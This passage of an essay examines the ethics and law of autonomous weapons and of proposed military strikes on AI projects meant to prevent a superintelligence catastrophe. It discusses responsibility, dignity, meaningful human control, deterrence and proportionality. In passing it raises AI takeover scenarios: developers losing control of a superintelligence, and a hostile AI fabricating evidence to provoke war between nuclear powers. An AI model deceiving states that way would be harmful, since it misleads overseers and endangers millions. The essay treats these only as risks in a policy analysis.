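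Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that existing rules about commanders fill the responsibility gap. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the army left him in his unit. Schieman holds that Green's superiors share the blame because they should have known that he could not be trusted to distinguish fighters from civilians. The law similarly holds commanders responsible for crimes they had enough information to foresee and did not try to prevent. Schieman would apply the same standard to an officer who sends out a machine with known moral limitations, and he is inclined to keep that standard even if it seems unfair to commanders.

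But Green's superiors were guilty of negligence, while Green himself was guilty of murder. If a machine takes Green's place, only the negligence remains, and even that may be absent if the commander tested the weapon properly and had no warning. Sparrow can therefore say that Schieman has found someone to blame for careless deployment but not for the killing itself. Schieman replies that a weapon without moral understanding is only a tool, however sophisticated, so there is no separate killer to blame. This seems right for any weapon armies have today, but less clearly right for the AI in Sparrow's example, which understands that the soldiers are surrendering and has its own reasons for killing them.

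In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) rejects the first premise. He imagines two countries that agree to settle a dispute by sending only robots to fight in an area without civilians. Nobody would die, yet he thinks Sparrow's theory would still forbid the war, which he regards as absurd. The example does not refute Sparrow, because his principle requires someone to answer for deaths and this war causes none. A better test would compare soldiers who wrongly kill 100 civilians and could be punished for it with robots that wrongly kill ten, for which nobody could be punished. Many people would choose the robots. This suggests that having someone to punish is important, but that saving enough lives can be more important. Sparrow could answer that wars would become more brutal over time if nobody could be punished for crimes in them, but that answer depends on a prediction about how armies would behave,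 so it does not justify forbidding the weapons whatever their effects.

### How much of the gap remains

Sparrow has narrowed his own responsibility argument. In 2007 he already thought that the autonomous weapons of the time were similar enough to long-range artillery for commanders to be held responsible for them. In *Robots and Respect* he concedes that the argument probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have. Some may have no agency, in which case they only carry out the intentions of the people who launch them.

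Sparrow's comments on the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 fit this view. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he said it was not clear to him that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the type of target and the gas station. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. If it is, there are people who could be charged with it. Sparrow still supports a ban and expects armies to hand more targeting decisions to machines unless people unite to stop them.

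Finding someone to charge may not be enough to close the responsibility gap. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026) that nobody has yet closed it in a way that takes the wider meaning of responsibility seriously. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes responsibility to be a relationship in which one person answers to another. She thinks current work on "responsible AI" concentrates on whether systems comply with the law, although not everything lawful is ethical. This brings responsibility close to dignity, because on her account a general's signature on a blank check would not be enough unless the general also treated the people the weapon might kill as human beings who were owed an answer.

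### Death by algorithm

The American philosopher Peter Asaro and the South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argue that nobody may be killed unless a human has first weighed the value of their life. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro compares lethal decisions with legal ones and argues that convicting people by software would be unjust even if the verdicts were accurate, because justice requires a person to consider the case. Heyns (2017) calls such killing "death by algorithm". He objects that the machine reduces its victim to data and that no one is there who might see an individual and decide to hold fire.

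Artillery is a difficult case for this argument. A gun crew shelling a trench 20 kilometres away does not weigh the life of each soldier in it, and few people think this makes artillery immoral. Sparrow gives the similar example of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. Asaro and Heyns could say that the officer at least judged the people there to be legitimate targets. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to attack the same trench can make the same judgement. If dignity requires someone to weigh each life separately, it rules out most modern weapons. If it requires only a judgement about the people likely to be in a certain place at a certain time, it permits many autonomous ones.

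Landmines are a closer comparison, because the victim sets off the mine and nobody decides at that moment that the person should die. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. However, campaigners for the treaty mostly emphasised the civilians whom mines kill and maim, often years after a war has ended. Anti-tank mines also kill without anyone making that decision, and they remain legal. Sparrow told Jacobin that it is "hard to get too worried" about them.

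In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow tries to rescue the idea behind the dignity argument. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, what we do to people must express an attitude towards them as persons. If the robot itself does the killing, no person has any attitude towards the victim, so that relationship is missing. But Sparrow admits that it makes at least as much sense to regard the robot as a tool. The commander then has a relationship with the victim, and the question is whether using this tool is disrespectful.

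Sparrow argues that killing people with autonomous weapons is disrespectful, partly because of convention. Surveys have found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and he takes this to mean that most people see it as treating human beings like vermin. He compares it to mutilating an enemy's corpse. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, and the dead soldier feels nothing, but mutilation is still a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow concludes that the case against autonomous weapons is weaker than some critics have claimed but still strong enough to justify a ban.

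Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. People disliked self-checkout machines in supermarkets until they got used to them, and artillery no longer seems disrespectful either. Sparrow can accept this and still say that people should follow the convention while it exists, as they do with conventions about treating corpses. It is harder for him to say how much weight the convention should have. Most people would allow someone to mistreat a corpse if that were the only way to save a child. So if autonomous weapons saved many civilians, the disrespect expressed by using them might not be enough reason to ban them. Sparrow's argument is more persuasive where the weapons would save few lives or none.

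### Heller and his critics

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons have idealised human soldiers. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that the dignity objection wrongly treats the machine as deciding the way a person does, when people decide what kinds of target it will attack and the machine carries out their decision. He points out that soldiers already fire into areas where they suspect an enemy is hiding, without knowing whom they will hit. His most general complaint is that such objections would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons killed fewer civilians. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution", because soldiers are often biased and irrational in combat.

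Schwarz and Renic answered Heller in 2025. They say that critics don't have to believe that machines make human decisions, because the objection is that a machine now fills a role that used to require human judgement. A soldier who fires into a treeline may not know who is there, but understands what it means to kill a person. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. Some of his evidence that machines recognise objects well comes from companies' publicity, including a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

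Heller is right that a theory of dignity has to say how many extra deaths it would accept, and Schwarz and Renic do not give a figure. Their best point is that a soldier who understands what killing means can refuse an order or stop when something looks wrong. This protects civilians as well as expressing respect for them, but it is a reason to keep people involved only if they have enough time and information to use their judgement. Heller replied to his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

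### Meaningful human control

Many diplomats and campaigners hope to meet both worries by requiring "meaningful human control" over every attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting this idea at the centre of the debate. Article 36, named after the rule in Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons, began promoting the phrase in 2013. The phrase attracted wide support partly because it left open how much control is enough.

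The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to attack only fighters, the system must hold back when the evidence shows that someone is not a fighter.
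- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires someone to approve each shot. A ship's automatic defences might meet both if they fire only at incoming missiles and a captain who understands them switches them on when no civilian aircraft are nearby. A weapon can also fail one or both conditions even if a person approves every attack.

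Schwarz and Renic describe operators who must approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Suppose the software lists a baker because he shares a phone with a fighter. If the operator has no time to discover this, the strike will go ahead even though the commander's reason for attacking does not apply to the baker. The software and operator together therefore fail the tracking condition. The operator probably fails the tracing condition too, having little idea why the software chose the baker or how often it is wrong.

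The senior officers who bought the software and set the pace may understand it much better than the operator does. If they know its error rate and what a 45-second check will miss, they can be held responsible for the baker's death, so there is no responsibility gap. The risk is that investigators will instead blame the operator, whose name is on the approval and who had the least power to change the system. Sparrow raised part of this problem in 2007 when he asked whether a fighter pilot could still be responsible for an attack after relying on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe.

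Meaningful human control addresses concerns about responsibility better than concerns about dignity. Someone who understands the weapon can be held responsible for what it does, even from a distance. But if Asaro and Heyns are right that a person must weigh each victim's life, then neither the captain nor the hurried operator has done so. Meeting that requirement would mean slowing attacks down or banning weapons that target people, whereas meaningful human control would allow some of those weapons.

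### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. More than 120 countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, want a legally binding agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked for one by 2026. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict where, for how long and against what the rest can operate. By the summer of 2026, according to Moffett, the UN and the Red Cross were warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

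The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They generally argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient, or that it is too early to write new ones. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "control", which leaves commanders more room to decide what is appropriate. The talks work by consensus, so any of these countries can block a decision.

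In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and report back in 2026, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts are due to finish the text in 2028, but governments have still not decided whether it will be legally binding.

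If the consensus breaks down, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with anti-personnel mines. That ban made mines much less acceptable, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. But Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, withdrew from the ban in 2025 and 2026 because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.

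## Attacking AI projects to prevent a catastrophe

Autonomous weapons mostly raise questions about how armies fight, while attacks on AI projects raise the question of whether a state may use force at all against people who have attacked nobody. Two fears motivate proposals for such attacks. One is that developers will lose control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that it will kill everyone. The other is that a country will keep control of its superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries.

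### The proposals

In March 2023 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI models. He wrote that states enforcing the ban should track every advanced chip sold and, if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

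Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, or for violence more generally. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He said the allies should carry out these strikes even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce their policy in advance, because he thinks both world wars started when states failed to make clear what they would fight over. He also distinguished the lawful force behind any law or treaty from unlawful force, and said he had called only for law and a treaty.

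In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, put a similar idea into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a level that many leading models had already passed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

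Article XII of the draft treaty permits "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. A member state may take them on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or intends to do so imminently. These actions are a last resort, so except in emergencies, states must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

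*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on rivalry between states instead of agreement. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. They might start with spying, then move to covert cyberattacks, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the reasoning as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and so will forcibly prevent it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and they want governments to build their strategy on it. Their prediction that states would make such attacks could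 be correct even if the attacks would be morally unjustified.

The most cautious proposal comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. News coverage focused on the report's discussion of sabotage and bombing. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents the report as a call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. But the sabotage passage Wilkins quotes describes what a country that had fallen behind "could" try, and an exercise might well show that the United States should not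 intervene.

### Just cause

A project that might cause a catastrophe by accident does not meet the first condition of Walzer's test for striking first, a manifest intent to injure. Its developers want a useful product, and they would die with everyone else if they lost control of it. Nor are they preparing an attack. The test also requires that waiting would greatly increase the risk, which is easier to show. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance to act would come before the danger was visible.

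Defenders of a strike could say that Walzer's test was made for armies, which rarely do great harm unintentionally. A laboratory that handled a deadly virus carelessly could start a pandemic without wanting to, and its neighbours would not have to wait for proof of malice. This is a reasonable objection to requiring intent, but the neighbours would know that the virus existed and that it killed people. With AI, the attacker would have to show that a particular project was likely to produce a superintelligence and that its developers would probably lose control of it, and experts disagree about both.

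A government that fears domination can at least look for hostile intent, but so far China's AI policy shows little sign of it. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Without evidence of intent, the case for attack rests on a rival's growing power, which Grotius and Walzer both rejected as a just cause.

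The two fears also lead to different answers on right intention. If the danger is that any superintelligence might kill everyone, a government that bombs a rival's project and continues its own does not remove it. Yudkowsky's proposal and the draft treaty meet the requirement of right intention because they would stop the attackers' projects too. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China gets it first. That advice makes sense for a country afraid of falling behind, but not for one that thinks the technology would kill everyone.

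### Osirak and Stuxnet

Yudkowsky's precedent is Israel's attack on Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel said that Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear bombs. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

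Israel had a stronger case for treating Iraq as an enemy than a state would have for treating an AI company as one. Iraq had fought against Israel and had never made peace with it, and everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. If the attack on Osirak was unjustified even so, a strike on a civilian AI project is harder to defend. A supporter of such strikes could answer that the Security Council was wrong. Yudkowsky argues that without the attack Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack instead led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which would mean that the strike made the danger worse.

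Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without killing anyone. Sabotage of this kind needs less justification than bombing. Walzer has suggested that force short of war should have its own, more permissive rules, which philosophers call jus ad vim. But Stuxnet did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026.

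Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes as precedents for Protective Actions. The examples show that powerful states sometimes attack programmes they fear, but not that the attacks were justified. They also don't show what would happen if the target had nuclear weapons, since neither Iraq nor Iran had any.

### Whether developers are liable to attack

McMahan argues that people are liable to attack if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they intend no harm. One of his examples is a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence if nothing else will work, because the driver chose an activity that carries a small risk of killing people, while the pedestrian did nothing to create the danger.

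AI developers seem more responsible than that driver because they know about the risk, and some of their leaders have described it publicly. Scher and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Someone who builds the technology after saying this can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, though he might argue that others would build it less carefully.

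However, the driver becomes liable only when the car is heading for someone. Nobody may shoot motorists on their way to work because one of them might later lose control. A project that would never have produced a dangerous AI threatens nobody, so on McMahan's theory its developers have not lost their right not to be attacked, even if the attacker had good reason to fear the project. The attacker may have an excuse, but has still wronged them. Some philosophers instead base liability on the evidence available at the time. On that view the developers could be liable, but only if the evidence were strong.

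Even if senior developers were liable, most people in a data centre would not be. Electricians, cleaners and security guards have little influence over what a company trains. The necessity rule would also forbid killing anyone if disabling the chips would work equally well. McMahan's theory therefore gives more support to sabotage that harms only machines than to an airstrike.

### Who has the authority

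A state that signs a treaty and then secretly breaks it has weak grounds to object when the other members enforce it, because it accepted the rules and benefited when others followed them. Enforcement must still be necessary and proportionate, and the people living near a targeted data centre did not personally consent to the treaty or its enforcement.

A state that never signed the draft treaty has not accepted its terms. To justify a strike on such a state, the treaty relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and most governments that read the article more broadly extend it only to imminent attacks. Treaty members can agree among themselves not to treat a strike as aggression, but their agreement does not waive the rights of a non-signatory. Yudkowsky grants that most international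 agreements bind only their signatories and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary.

One of Yudkowsky's critics imagines Uganda training an AI to find a cure for a disease that its people suffer from. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, countries with which Uganda had no agreement would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused. Under the draft treaty, the body that reviewed the attack would at first consist of the United States and China, the two countries that have done most to create the danger. Having rivals review the attack is better than having no review, but they would do so only after the bombing. The Security Council could authorise force beforehand, but the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain could each veto attacks on their own projects.

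Private sabotage lacks legitimate authority. Private people can take their grievances to a court, as Aquinas argued, and can also campaign for new laws. Being convinced that the stakes are enormous does not give someone legitimate authority, since many people sincerely hold incompatible convictions. Someone who attacked a data centre or its staff would be committing a crime.

### Last resort and the chance of success

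Before attacking, a state must try less harmful methods that could work. Against most countries, cutting off the supply of chips might be enough. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines these chips require. China has begun making its own AI chips, so a cutoff would work less well against the country that American planners worry about most. The critic who raised the Uganda example also points out that governments that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it could spend trillions on making it safe.

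If rivals fear domination, the leading state could try to reassure them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would be damaging to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI models, or take steps that would make it difficult or impossible to use AI this way. But the United States might no longer find a promise worth keeping once AI had made it far stronger, and a later president might have different goals.

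Patell and Guest think reassurance could still help because rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver total superiority, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would use it against them. A modest increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defending MAIM, wrote in 2025 that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. However, even a sincere promise of restraint would not help if the AI escaped its owner's control.

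Critics also doubt that sabotage would succeed. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Unlike a missile launch, which is sudden and visible, AI improves gradually, so rivals may not agree on when a project has become dangerous. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable. Copies of a model can also survive the destruction of the building where a company trained it.

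Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that disabling a threatening AI project would be relatively easy, because a state can choose among many methods, from hacking to missiles. They also want the threat of sabotage to make sabotage unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues partly agree. They think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

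The reply makes deterrence more plausible, but it doesn't show that an attack would achieve its aim. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Destroying the leading American projects might therefore gain only about that much time, unless the attacker was willing to keep bombing the projects that took the lead next. An attack could even raise the risk if the victim rebuilt in secret and spent less time on safety.

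### Proportionality with invented numbers

The proportionality sum described earlier compares the expected harm a strike prevents with the expected harm it causes. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a strike would cut this risk to 0.9%. The strike would save 8 million lives in expectation. If it also had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, it would cause 10 million deaths in expectation and so be disproportionate.

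The result changes if the project is more dangerous, and changes back if the strike is less effective or the war more likely:

| Extinction risk | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved | Chance of war | Expected deaths | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One-tenth | 8 million | 1% | 10 million | No |
| 10% | One-tenth | 80 million | 1% | 10 million | Yes |
| 10% | One-hundredth | 8 million | 1% | 10 million | No |
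| 10% | One-tenth | 80 million | 10% | 100 million | No |

If the other figures in the first row stay the same, the strike becomes proportionate once the extinction risk exceeds 1.25%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about AI in general, and the risk from one project, which is what a strike would reduce, could be much smaller.

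Many just war theorists would reject the calculation even if the numbers were reliable, because it allows other people's safety to justify killing electricians and neighbours who have done nothing to become liable to attack. The calculation also tends to favour attack when the possible harm is huge, and this problem is most severe here. If it counted the trillions of future people who would never be born after an extinction, it would favour bombing a data centre to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

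Those who accept lesser-evil justifications must give some weight to the number of lives at stake. Most of them would permit a strike that killed 50 people if it were certain to save 8 billion. They disagree about whether a small chance of saving billions can justify killing 50 people for certain. Theorists who reject such a strike must explain why the chance should count for so little. If they permit it, they need some way to keep speculative dangers from justifying almost any attack.

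### Extinction as a supreme emergency

Human extinction would be worse than the Nazi victory that Walzer had in mind, so it is grave enough to count as a supreme emergency. It is much less clear whether the threat is also close enough. In 1940 Germany had already conquered most of western Europe, whereas no superintelligence exists and experts disagree about when, or whether, one will.

Supporters of early action can argue that imminence should depend on how soon the last chance to prevent the disaster will pass, rather than how soon the disaster will come. If AI began improving itself so fast that it became unstoppable within weeks, a government that waited for clear evidence would wait too long. This is a fair point about urgency, but a government would still need to know that the last chance had arrived, and on this argument clear evidence may come too late.

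Every state that feared a rival could also claim the exception. China could claim a supreme emergency because of American AI companies, and Russia could claim one because of both countries. The critic who raised the Uganda example also imagines China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or have its data centres bombed, and expects that Washington would refuse and probably speed up its research. Americans who would consider that attack unjust need to explain why the same reasoning would justify an American attack on China.

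A state could also attack because of a false alarm. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American and British governments wrongly claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The same critic suggests that a hostile AI could fabricate similar evidence of secret data centres and get nuclear powers to fight each other. A lower standard of proof would make such a deception easier.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

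In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Under Additional Protocol I, the legality of such a strike depends on how the particular building was being used. A data centre that runs software for choosing military targets makes an effective contribution to military action, so an enemy may attack it if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. One that handles only bank payments and hospital records is a civilian object, even if an American company owns it.

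Many data centres serve both military and civilian users. An attacker may then treat the building as a military objective, but must count the harm to civilians who depend on its other services. If a strike would cut off a hospital's records, the attacker must count the deaths likely to result from that, as well as the deaths of staff inside the building. The attacker also has to verify the military use beforehand. That is difficult because cloud companies move work between sites, and nothing on the outside of the building shows whose data it holds.

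A cluster that trains a civilian model in peacetime fits these rules badly, because there is no military action for it to contribute to and preventing a future catastrophe is not a "concrete and direct military advantage". In a war, a cluster that the army planned to use could qualify, because the Protocol considers an object's purpose as well as its present use. But a government that bombs a foreign company's cluster because of what its model might become would be starting the armed conflict itself. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centres for their possible future use "the height of recklessness".
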